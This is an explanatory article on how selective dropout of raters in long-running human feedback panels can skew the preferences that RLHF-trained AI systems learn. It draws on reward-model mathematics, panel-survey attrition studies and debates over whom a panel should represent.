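# Selective attrition in long-running human feedback panels and its effect on the values AI systems learn

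## How people's ratings become a model's learned values

Selective attrition occurs when the people who leave a panel differ from those who stay in something that affects their answers. Survey researchers know it from studies that interview the same households every year and reach fewer of them each time. It can also occur when companies train chat assistants. They pay people, or ask their users, to judge the assistants' outputs, often going back to the same people for months, and train the next version on those judgments. If the people who quit or lose their contracts want different things from an assistant than those who remain, the assistant may come to suit those who remain.

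A rater is anyone whose judgment of a model's output is used in training, such as a contractor, a crowd worker, or an app user who taps a thumbs-up. A feedback panel is a group of raters whose judgments a developer collects repeatedly. The target population is the people whose preferences the panel should represent.

### One training cycle

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It can then continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to turn it into something people can talk to. When the task is a sum or a piece of code, they can check the answer and reward the model if it is correct. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on his textbook about training with human feedback, that this fails when there is no answer to look up, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.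 In those cases, developers use people's preferences instead.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. Raters rank outputs. The developer then combines the rankings where several people judged the same outputs, trains a reward model to predict the rankings, and trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

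Suppose the request is for a short poem about a goldfish. The current system writes two, and a rater picks one. Developers ask for a choice because judging is much easier than writing. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early one had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers still reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before they train the reward model. A rater who slightly prefers the first poem therefore contributes the same data as one who finds the second offensive.

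The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The usual way to fit it goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their formula gives the probability that response X wins against response Y:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_X - r_Y)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Rearranging the formula gives r_X - r_Y = log(P/(1 - P)), the log-odds of the choice. If 75 of 100 judgments favour X, the odds are three to one and the gap between the scores is log 3, about 1.1. If 90 of 100 do, the gap is log 9, about 2.2. Only the gaps matter, since adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

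P here is a pooled figure, the share of all judgments thrown together, and this is easy to miss. A 60–40 split can come from a hundred people who all waver between the two poems. It can also come from sixty people who would always choose X and forty who would always choose Y. The reward model ends up with the same gap in both cases, about 0.4. In the second case that gap is really a head count, so it moves when heads leave. (Real datasets rarely hold a hundred judgments of one pair. The reward model pools across similar prompts and responses instead, so the log-odds reading is what the fit approximates rather than something it reproduces exactly.)

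Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the sum over all comparisons of

-log[1/(1 + exp(-(r_chosen - r_rejected)))]

with one term for each comparison and none for each person. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write out the standard dataset as a list of entries, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. It has no column for who did the judging. Suppose ten people rate answers. One of them likes short answers and supplies 100 comparisons, while the other nine like long answers and supply ten each. Short answers win 100 of 190 comparisons, and the reward model scores them slightly higher, although nine raters out of ten prefer the opposite. A developer can correct for this with weights, numbers that make some raters' judgments count for more or less, but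 the plain loss does not.

The system is then trained by writing responses, which the reward model scores. The training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Raters never see most of these responses. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the system directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Its loss has the same logistic shape, with one term per comparison, so the point about counting applies here too. The system's "learned values" are the pattern of outputs it favours after training, and the term doesn't imply that it has beliefs or feelings.

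The cycle then repeats with the new system's outputs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on them, and trained new systems against those reward models. The cycle is repeated because a reward model's training data contains few very good responses. An improved system produces more of them, and new ratings of those responses should make the reward model's scores more accurate at the top of the range. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic typically ran the loop weekly, with crowd workers talking to the newest model. One cycle of collection and retraining is a round; survey researchers call the collection step a wave.

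Developers keep old comparisons, so a rater who leaves does not disappear from the data immediately. Meta, for example, started Llama 2 with about 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the mixture throughout the process. But old comparisons cover only old outputs, so a rater who left after the third round has no say over the kinds of answers that first appear in the ninth.

Much of the research on repeated rounds cannot show this effect because it uses no human raters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a simulation study, uses a large fixed reward model to supply the preference labels instead. This is a reasonable way to study the effect of repetition alone, but it holds constant the preferences behind the labels, which attrition would change.

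### Four kinds of feedback panel

Contracted raters work for the developer or, more often, for a data vendor. Lambert describes a typical smaller purchase, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out much of the early material, but the data should visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Larger contracts vary a good deal, and Meta's data collection for Llama 2 ran to 14 stages. One person's stay may be shorter than a contract or run across several. Raters can resign, but the buyer and the vendor largely decide who stays. Coyne reports that when OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it counted it against them if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

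The work has also become more specialised. In June 2026 the technology news site dev.ua reported on a project at the data company Snorkel to improve Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. In the project, freelance software developers compare code from two models and choose the better version, without knowing which versions they are judging.

Crowd workers pick up tasks on a platform, usually without a fixed term, so the decision to leave is mostly theirs. Developers can still choose and remove workers, so a crowd panel can be heavily selected even without a test for agreement. Coyne notes that in its 2022 work, Anthropic did not filter crowd workers by how far they agreed with anyone, but chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and banned a small number for very poor data.

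People who use AI products also act as raters, though they may not think of themselves that way. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Companies do not always train on these clicks; some use them only to compare models. OpenAI trained an April 2025 ChatGPT update using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. Users remain in this kind of panel for as long as they keep using the product and rating answers. They leave without notice, often without realizing that they have left a panel.

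A company can also drop a user's clicks from the training data without telling anyone. Cai and Li propose a method for doing this that can rely on thin evidence about any one user. The product shows answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and the method estimates how attentive each user is from how often that user picks the stronger one. If users overall pick the stronger model 70% of the time and one person picks it half the time, that person's estimated attentiveness is zero, the same as for someone tossing a coin. The filter then removes that person's labels. It would also remove the labels of an attentive user whose tastes differ from the majority's.

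The fourth kind is the public-input panel, for which a developer recruits people because of whom they might represent. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how models should behave. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out intended model behaviour, found broad agreement, and changed the document in some places where people disagreed with it. The answers reached the model through a written text rather than through a reward model fitted to choices. In a related approach, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside body chosen to be representative writes the principles itself. The organiser decides how long such an exercise runs, and participants can drop out before it ends. A single survey becomes a feedback panel in the full sense only if the organiser surveys the same people again. OpenAI wrote in March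 2026 that it was investing in such public feedback mechanisms.

Any of these panels can drift in three ways. Dropout, or attrition, is the loss of members over time, whether they choose to leave or the developer removes them. Fatigue is a change in how a remaining rater judges, caused by the length or burden of the work. Self-selection is people deciding whether to join and how much feedback to give. In a dataset that does not record who made each judgment, all three appear as the same shift in the pooled choices.

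### Human ratings beside AI feedback in 2026

Human raters no longer supply most of the feedback in many training pipelines. A language model can also compare two responses, and Lambert writes in *Lecture 7* that this became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. Cost is an obvious reason, since he puts a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more and an AI label at under one cent.

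In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on either human or AI-generated preference data, spending the same amount on each. They estimated that a human example cost $1.30 and a synthetic one cost one to two cents. Models trained on synthetic data got most of the way to their best results within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summarisation.

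This is good evidence about cost but weak evidence about whose preferences a model learns. Banerjee and colleagues measured quality by how often an AI judge preferred a model's answer to a reference answer. They checked the judge against two human annotators, both of whom had co-written the paper, on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. A judge can match typical opinion that closely and still miss what a minority of users want.

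Written criteria have taken over another part of the raters' work. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The answer must include exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and should also be clear and engaging. An AI judge scores responses against the rubric, and the score serves as the reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision where answers cannot be checked automatically. Experts write some rubrics, and language models generate many others. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write more general principles and a model applies them when it compares responses.

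It is hard for outsiders to tell how much human rating remains. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) says human feedback "continues to play a central role". This seems to conflict with AI feedback being the default, but both can be true if AI supplies most of the labels and people supply the ones developers trust most. Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact balance in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives no numbers and confirms only that crowd workers still help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

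People still set the objectives and build the benchmarks, according to Manning, which publishes Lambert's textbook. They also write the principles, and someone has to check that an AI judge agrees with human opinion. In some of the research Lambert cites, sending hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI gave the best results. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, which simply split the budget between the two, mixed data generally did worse than the better single source.

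Panel membership still matters, and in one respect it may matter more than before. When a developer tunes an AI judge to match a few thousand human choices and then uses it to label millions of comparisons, any slant in the human choices can carry over to all of those labels.

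## The argument that dropout skews learned values, and whom a panel should represent

A feedback panel can lose half its members with no effect on the model, as long as those who leave have the same tastes as those who stay. Dropout skews learned values only if four things are true together:

1. Some raters are more likely to leave than others.
2. The raters who are more likely to leave want different things from the model.
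3. Training carries the panel's changed make-up into the reward model.
4. The developer meant the panel to represent the people who left.

If all four hold, the system's learned values lean towards the stayers.

Suppose again that sixty raters always choose poem X and forty always choose poem Y. If half of the Y group quits, the next round of judgments splits 60 to 20, so X wins 75% of the time and the gap between the two reward scores grows from about 0.4 to 1.1. If half of each group quits, the gap stays the same. It also stays the same if older raters quit twice as often as younger ones, as long as both age groups split 60–40 over the poems. A developer who notices that the Y group has shrunk can count each remaining Y vote twice to restore the 60–40 split. If the developer only wanted a model that writes poems like X, losing the people who prefer Y does no harm.

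Survey panels and citizens' assemblies keep attendance records, which can show whether some people leave more than others. It is harder to establish whether the people who leave want different things. Researchers can compare their earlier answers with those of people who stayed, but nobody records what the leavers would have said afterwards. Evidence on whether training passes those differences on to a model comes from simulations, from fine-tuning experiments in which researchers deliberately change the mix of raters, and from comparisons between models' answers and opinion polls. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites two such comparisons when it warns that over-representing some groups among annotators can bias a model. The comparisons are weaker evidence about dropout, because a model's opinions also come from its pretraining text and from the instructions the raters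 followed.

Whom a panel should represent depends on what the developer has said the panel is for and on whether the developer was free to choose that purpose, so no experiment can answer the question.

### Choosing a target population

Saying that a panel should represent "humanity" gives little guidance. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that people value conflicting things, so there are almost no preferences that everyone shares. It distinguishes the people who build, regulate, profit from or use an AI system from the larger group it affects, directly or indirectly.

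Developers have chosen to represent groups of very different sizes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) took its principles from a representative sample of US adults. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 report on public input that its systems should reflect the values of "all the people we serve". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel raised the more basic question of whether the parties to represent are individuals or states.

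The choice of whom a panel should represent determines who counts as missing from it. Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription because the answers annoy her is no longer an OpenAI customer, but she is still a member of the public, and the model may still affect her workplace or her children's homework.

"Representative" also has more than one meaning. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace a statistical sense, in which a sample supports accurate conclusions about a population, and an older political one, in which some people stand for others. To assess a panel in the statistical sense, organisers can check that it matches the population on age or region. They cannot check traits nobody has recorded, such as patience with long answers, but random selection makes a rough match on those likely too. The statistician Margaret Hogg,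 whom Chasalow and Levy quote, argued that only a random sample justifies drawing conclusions about traits one cannot test from those one has tested. Dropout removes that justification, even though the panel may still match the census on age and region, because whoever remains after a year is there partly by chance and partly by choice.

The traits that matter are those that affect both whether people take part and how they answer. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), which deals with people who label tweets, recommends identifying these traits first and then comparing the annotators with the population on each one.

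### What raters are for

Whether a developer meant a panel to represent anyone depends on the job it gave the raters, which cannot be inferred from the training method. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, stress that RLHF is a technique for putting norms into a system, and that those norms can come from experts or from the affected public. Coyne distinguishes three jobs. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, in which case their preferences count because they represent the wider population.

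InstructGPT is a clear example of extension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The researchers judged a set of outputs and measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also graded the candidates' own answers to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale. They looked for a grade of about six as well as the 75% agreement mentioned earlier, but used their judgment in the final choice. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it also asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

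When a rater leaves a panel like this, the developer can hire a replacement. If the remaining raters still agree with the researchers, the panel does its job as well as before, and the argument about skewed values fails at its last premise. The developer can check this agreement by giving the remaining raters examples that its own staff have already judged. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that they had aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, not that this group was the right source of preferences.

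They also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and its members preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. This is reassuring about overall quality, but GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so the comparison is little evidence about questions on which people divide. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters inside it. A small part of what the models had learned was therefore specific to the raters they were trained on.

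Even a panel meant only to apply the developer's judgment can drift, because instructions leave many choices to the raters. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing alarm, but these aims conflict. Raters who rank them differently will pick different replies while still following the instructions. If the developer has no settled view on the ranking, the raters use their own, which can change when the panel's membership changes.

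When raters supply evidence, the damage from dropout depends on what the evidence is about. For the correct dose of a medicine, one of Coyne's examples, expertise matters, so a panel gets worse if its pharmacists leave and better if its guessers do, whatever either group's share of the population. Some facts about harm are more complicated because the people harmed may be the only ones who see it coming. Coyne argues that for these facts a panel needs a wide range of raters more than it needs the right proportions.

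When the question is instead whether a song lyric offends people in a given community, the panel works like an opinion poll, and selective dropout biases it as it would any poll. In principle, the developer can correct this bias by using similar people's answers to estimate accurately what those who left would have said. Written reasons may also help. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collects the values behind a crowd's choices on contested prompts and turns them into explicit scoring criteria. A criterion can stay in use after the person who inspired it leaves, but it won't reflect any later change in that person's views.

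A panel's most demanding role is to act as an authority. Coyne compares a panel in this role to a "mini-legislature". Nobody elected its members, so their claim to decide anything rests on being a random, representative group and on the developer agreeing to follow them. Selective dropout weakens that claim even when it leaves the result unchanged. In the poem example, counting the twenty remaining Y votes twice gives the right estimate of public taste, but the twenty people who left have still had no say.

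The nearest working parallel is the citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people meet for several days to advise on policy. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, tie an assembly's legitimacy to how well it represents the population, and they report that young, minority, less educated and less securely housed members drop out more often. They attribute this to problems such as lost childcare or a changed shift, which people with less money have fewer ways to work around. Organisers keep alternates on standby or, as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes, choose a larger panel from the start, and under both methods each remaining member still has one vote.

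It also makes little sense to treat raters as representatives and then remove them for disagreeing with the developer. Coyne calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat". If the developer still advertises the panel as representative, it appears to hand over responsibility for the model while keeping control of the answers.

One panel may do several of these jobs at once. Coyne recommends deciding question by question, leaving tone largely to the developer, judging offensiveness by evidence about community standards, and referring political controversy to a panel with authority. The same resignation could then make a model's handling of elections less legitimate without affecting its tone.

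### Four ways of leaving

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports removing more than 350 annotators who had each failed quality checks at least twice. This is acceptable whatever the panel's role, if the checks really detect inattention. A question with one obvious answer is a safer check than a test of agreement. If the panel has authority, the developer should replace each person removed with someone similar, especially if those who fail tend to be people who rate late at night after another job.

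Suppose a panel rates violent content, and its most sensitive members leave within a month because the material distresses them. If the raters are there to extend the judgment of the developer's staff, the developer can notice the change by comparing the remaining raters' answers with staff answers. If the panel is a poll of what the public finds disturbing, the loss is severe, because leaving is a sign of the reaction the poll should measure. If the panel has authority, its working conditions have excluded a group from a decision that concerns them. Distress does not always mean strict judgment, since some people may be upset by material they would still allow. Nobody could reasonably ask the members who left to continue, so the developer would have to learn their views in a less harmful way.

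**Users who leave because they dislike the model.** Whether their departure makes a panel unrepresentative depends on how the company defines the target population. If the target is "current users", people who leave the panel also leave the population. A company could lose every user who hates flattery and truthfully report that its raters match its users. To avoid this, it has to define the target before people leave, for example as everyone who signed up in a given year. Even that may be too narrow. OpenAI drew its early customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the group towards the company's own networks. For tone, a company may be content to serve the people who like its product, but that is harder to defend for political questions, because the people who left still share a country with the people who use it.

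Satisfied users who stop rating still use the product, and they belong to any plausible target population. When they stop, complaints make up a larger share of the panel's feedback. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, like the one OpenAI added in April 2025, doesn't count people who were content and didn't click. If they liked the same answers as the people still clicking, the developer has lost only data, but if they liked different ones, the model may get better for its critics and worse for them. Non-voters usually know that there is an election, but users may have no idea that a click can help train a model, so not rating is a weaker sign than not voting that someone has given up their say.

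### Can dropout improve a panel?

Dropout can skew learned values, and the simplest case involves raters who answer at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater as either attending to a comparison or picking one of the two answers at random, with equal chances. Suppose attentive raters choose answer X 80% of the time, but half the panel picks at random. X then wins only 65% of comparisons, and the gap between the two answers' reward scores shrinks from about 1.4 to 0.6. If the careless half leaves, the gap recovers, and no preferences are lost because the random picks didn't reflect any.

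A further argument applies to questions with a right answer, where a panel that loses its weaker judges can improve as it gets smaller. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that when voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. But a smaller group can do better if its members are more accurate. Eleven such raters who are each right 60% of the time reach the correct majority verdict about 75% of the time, while five who are each right 70% of the time do so about 84% of the time.

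Even attentive people sometimes have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Losing ratings like these does not remove anyone's preferences from the data.

This is a good case for dropping inattentive raters and poor judges of fact, but it does not extend to preferences. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the jury theorem assumes there is a fact for the voters to get right. Someone who likes short answers is no less competent than someone who likes long ones. The theorem also requires independent judgments, and raters whom a developer has selected for agreement are likely to make the same mistakes.

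Inconsistent raters are also too common, and too different from the rest, to discard as noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to about a third of the pairs of similar items. The less consistent half of the raters judged content about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, so removing them would raise the average harm score. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a panel could lose its more lenient members without any visible change in its age or ethnic mix. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers that reflect no preference. A developer could then discard someone's three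 scores for a greeting and keep the same person's answers about harm.

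## Dropout: who leaves panels and when their leaving causes bias

The longest records of who leaves a panel come from longitudinal surveys, which question the same people year after year. Their members report on incomes, votes and families, and nobody trains a model on the answers, so the records apply to AI raters only by analogy. The analogy is strong for the arithmetic of dropout but weaker for people's reasons for leaving.

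### Rates of loss

The Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) has followed a sample of American families since 1968. *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data* (Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt, 1998) traced its 18,191 original members through 1989. The panel lost 12% of them in the first year and roughly 3% a year after that, and by 1989 only 49% still took part. Some of the rest had died, but about 44% of the original members still alive had dropped out.

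Panels with more frequent interviews can shrink much faster. The American National Election Studies panel of 2008–2009 interviewed people monthly around a presidential election and lost 36% of them in under a year, according to *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013). The LISS panel, which has sent monthly online questionnaires to a random sample of Dutch households since 2007, loses about 12% of its respondents each year, according to its *Methodology* page. At a steady 12% a year, a panel would lose half its members in five to six years, whereas the PSID took about two decades.

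Dropout also depends on how hard the organisers try to prevent it. *Demographic and Psychological Predictors of Panel Attrition* (Satherley, Milojev and colleagues, 2015) examined a yearly survey of New Zealand adults that began in 2009 with 6,518 people. Of these, 68% answered again in the second year and 60% in the third. In the fourth year some who had dropped out returned and the figure rose to 62%, probably because the organisers had started phoning people who didn't reply.

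A panel's response rate can also be very high or very low depending on whom it counts. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) covers a survey of US adults in late August 2026. Pew invited 5,602 panel members and 5,166 answered, a response rate of 92%. The cumulative response rate, which also counts people who declined the original invitation to join and people who joined but later left, was 3%. A data vendor who reports that 92% of its raters finished this week's batch is giving the first kind of figure, which excludes raters who had already quit.

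### Stayers, leavers and lurkers

All these rates count a person as either in the panel or out of it. In practice, people often participate irregularly, particularly online, where ignoring an email takes no effort. Lugtig (2014), in *Panel Attrition*, argued that researchers should classify people by their whole record of participation, and distinguished stayers, fast attriters, gradual attriters and "lurkers", who repeatedly stop and resume taking part.

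The method is latent-class analysis. Each person's history in the LISS panel becomes a string of 48 ones and zeros, one for each month from the panel's start to late 2011. The analysis then finds a small number of hidden groups, each with its own probability of answering in each month, that would together produce strings like the observed ones. The researcher chooses the number of groups but does not define in advance what a leaver looks like. Lugtig, Das and Scherpenzeel (2014), in *Nonresponse and attrition in a probability-based online panel for the general population*, chose nine groups. Ten or more fitted the data slightly better, but the extra groups were small and behaved much like the slow attriters.

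Two of the nine groups consist of people who joined in 2009. The other seven account for all 8,148 original members:

| Group | Share of original members | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 30% | Answered almost every month |
| Slow attriters | 19% | Answered 80–90% of the time, falling to about 60% |
| Fast attriters | 19% | Started leaving at once, gone within a year |
| One-year leavers | 14% | Started leaving after about a year |
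| Lurkers | 8% | Answered roughly every second month |
| Two-year leavers | 7% | Left after about two years |
| Never started | 3% | Agreed to join and then did not take part |

(Lugtig and colleagues themselves put the stayers at about 20%, because they divide by everyone who ever joined, including later recruits.)

Counting each panelist as either in or out can misclassify many of them. Suppose a researcher treats the first missed month as the moment of leaving, and a slow attriter answers with probability 0.85 each month. If the months are independent, the chance of answering every month for the first year is 0.85 to the twelfth power, or about 14%. The count would record about six out of seven slow attriters as gone within a year, although most of them were still answering in the fourth year. Counting who answered in one particular month is no better, because it classes lurkers as members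 or leavers more or less at random.

This matters more because the irregular members differ from one another. The median age was 52 for stayers, 38 for lurkers and 51 for people who left after two years, who looked much like stayers in other respects too. Averaging lurkers and two-year leavers together as "attrition" would describe neither group accurately. A Russian panel shows a similar mix. James (2023), in *Respondents for Nearly Three Decades*, reports that 40% of its members answered all ten waves, 43% left for good and 17% came and went. Permanent leavers there tended to be over 60, less educated or unwell, while those who came and went were more often young, single or unemployed.

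Participation in LISS dipped in the eighth month, when the invitation announced a complex set of questions about household income and assets. Most people who skipped that questionnaire came back, but Lugtig and colleagues think it led those who were already participating less to drop out sooner.

### Traits and life changes that precede leaving

Satherley and colleagues had complete data on 5,814 of the New Zealanders. They compared people who answered all four waves with those who withdrew formally, those who answered irregularly and those who never replied again. Holding other traits constant, men had 1.4 times women's odds of never replying after the first wave, and Māori had 1.6 times the odds of New Zealanders of European descent. Asian New Zealanders had 2.2 times the odds of withdrawing formally. People with more education were less likely to leave in either way. A person ten years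 older had a little over half the odds of never replying again.

Satherley and colleagues also found that personality and values predicted who left. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of conscientiousness was associated with 18% lower odds of falling silent. People who cared more about authority, influence and wealth were more likely to leave by either route, while caring about equality and peace made no detectable difference. These effects remained after adjusting for age, sex, education and many other factors, and some were as large as the demographic effects. This makes it harder to correct a panel using census figures, since no census records conscientiousness. The study did not test whether losing these people distorted any of the survey's results.

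People's circumstances, as well as their traits, matter to whether they leave a panel. *Attrition in the Swiss Household Panel*, by Voorpostel and Lipps, examines what people reported just before they left, using data from 1999 to 2009 on 6,931 households and 11,450 individuals. Among people whose households the interviewers could still reach, a change of partner roughly doubled the odds of permanent dropout, and moving into or out of work raised them by about three quarters. Changes in satisfaction with one's finances and in political interest also preceded leaving. Moving house had no significant effect in the paper's models.

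People with more political interest were less likely to leave, but people whose interest had recently risen were more likely to, as were people who had joined a club. Voorpostel and Lipps suggest that newly busy people give up whichever commitment is easiest to drop, such as a survey. They describe the effects overall as weak. They could study only changes that people reported, and no analysis can recover the rest. If someone divorced and then ignored the next interview, the data would not include the divorce.

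### Three kinds of missing answers

Whether a gap like that causes bias depends on how the missing answers relate to what the researcher already knows. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which Deng and colleagues describe for panels.

Data are **missing completely at random** when dropout is unrelated to anything about the person, recorded or not. For example, a vendor might close a fifth of its rater accounts by lottery to cut costs. The averages become noisier because fewer raters remain, but the dropout does not bias them.

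Ratings are **missing at random** when dropout depends on things the developer has recorded and is otherwise unrelated to raters' preferences. Suppose night-shift raters quit more often than day raters and also prefer shorter answers. The panel's average preference will drift towards longer answers. But if the night raters who quit have the same tastes as those who stay, the developer can use those who stay to represent those who quit. The name is misleading because dropout is random only among raters with the same record, not across the whole panel.

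Data are **missing not at random** when dropout depends on the unrecorded judgment even after the developer accounts for everything recorded. For example, among raters of the same age, on the same shift and with identical past choices, the ones who quit between two rounds might be those who have come to find the assistant's jokes tiresome. Their dislike would have appeared in the next round's comparisons, but nothing in the recorded data distinguishes them from colleagues who still enjoy the jokes.

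Dropout can depend on raters' preferences without falling into the third category, because the recorded information can include a person's own earlier answers, as Fitzgerald and colleagues stress. If raters who chose short answers in round three are more likely to quit before round four, but nothing after round three affects their decision, researchers can use their recorded round-three choices to correct for the dropout.

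The second case is hard to tell from the third. Suppose 20 of a panel's 100 raters leave before the second round, and 60 of the remaining 80 choose poem X. X has the support of 75 of the original 100 if the missing 20 would have split like everyone else, but only 60 if they left because they had come to prefer poem Y. The developer's records are identical in both cases. Deng and colleagues conclude that a panel's own data can never show whether dropout has biased it, and that detecting the bias requires an outside source, such as a refreshment sample of newly drawn people.

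### The bias of the stayers' average

A short formula gives the size of the error. Each original panel member has a probability p of staying and a judgment y. For a choice between poems X and Y, y is 1 for members who would choose X and 0 for those who would choose Y, so the mean of y is the share of the panel that prefers X.

Each person turns up in the next round with probability p, so in a large panel the average among those who remain is close to

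mean(p × y) / mean(p)

The bias is the difference between this and the average for everyone who started:

bias = mean(p × y)/mean(p) − mean(y)

Putting both terms over mean(p) gives

bias = [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p)

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of p and y, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. So

bias = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

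In the earlier example, sixty raters who prefer X all stay, and forty who prefer Y each have a one-half chance of staying. The mean of p is 0.8 and the mean of y is 0.6. The product p × y is 1 for the sixty and 0 for the rest, so its mean is also 0.6. The covariance is 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12, and dividing it by 0.8 gives 0.15, so X's share rises from 60% to 75%. A direct count gives the same share, since 60 of the 80 raters expected to remain prefer X.

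If answers are missing completely at random, p is unrelated to y, so the covariance and the bias are both zero, whatever the dropout rate. If answers are missing at random, the covariance can be large across the whole panel but is zero within each recorded group, such as night raters. If answers are missing not at random, some covariance remains within the groups.

An equivalent formula is sometimes easier to use. The bias equals the share of people lost multiplied by the gap between the stayers' average and the leavers' average. In the poem example that is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0), again 0.15. This formula also shows that a low loss rate limits the bias. If a panel loses 5% of its members, the share preferring X cannot shift by more than five points, even if every leaver preferred Y. In a panel that has lost 36%, the share could shift by up to 36 points, though the shift may be small if leavers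 and stayers have similar preferences.

When participation is very low, even a small difference in participation between groups can cause a large bias, because the difference is divided by the overall participation rate. Suppose half the public prefers X and half prefers Y, and 3.3% of the first group answer a survey, against 2.7% of the second. Overall participation is 3%, the same as the cumulative rate Pew Research Center reports. X then gets 55% among those who answer. A difference of 0.6 percentage points in participation, too small to notice in the field, produces a five-point error before any weighting.

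### Heavy loss with little bias

Dropout can badly bias a panel, but a good deal of evidence suggests that in many real panels it doesn't. The PSID is the best-known example, even though its leavers differed from its stayers at the outset. Among male heads of household aged 25 to 64, those who later left had earned about $17,000 in 1968, while those who stayed had earned about $21,300 (in 1982 dollars). More than half of the leavers had under twelve years of education, compared with less than a third of the stayers.

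Fitzgerald and colleagues then compared the 1989 panel with the Current Population Survey, a much larger government survey. The differences were small, although the 1968 figures might suggest that the panel had become too rich and too educated by then. Without any correction for dropout, average earnings of male heads were only about 3% higher in the panel than in the government survey. The share with under twelve years of education was 18% in one and 17% in the other. The two were similarly close on marriage.

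Part of the explanation is that the 1968 data did little to predict who would leave. The fullest set of traits Fitzgerald and colleagues tried reduced the uncertainty about who would leave by only about 7%. People's chances of staying did not vary much with income, so the covariance in the formula was small. Comparing stayers with leavers also exaggerates the bias, because when half the panel has gone, the stayers differ from the original panel by only half as much as they differ from the leavers.

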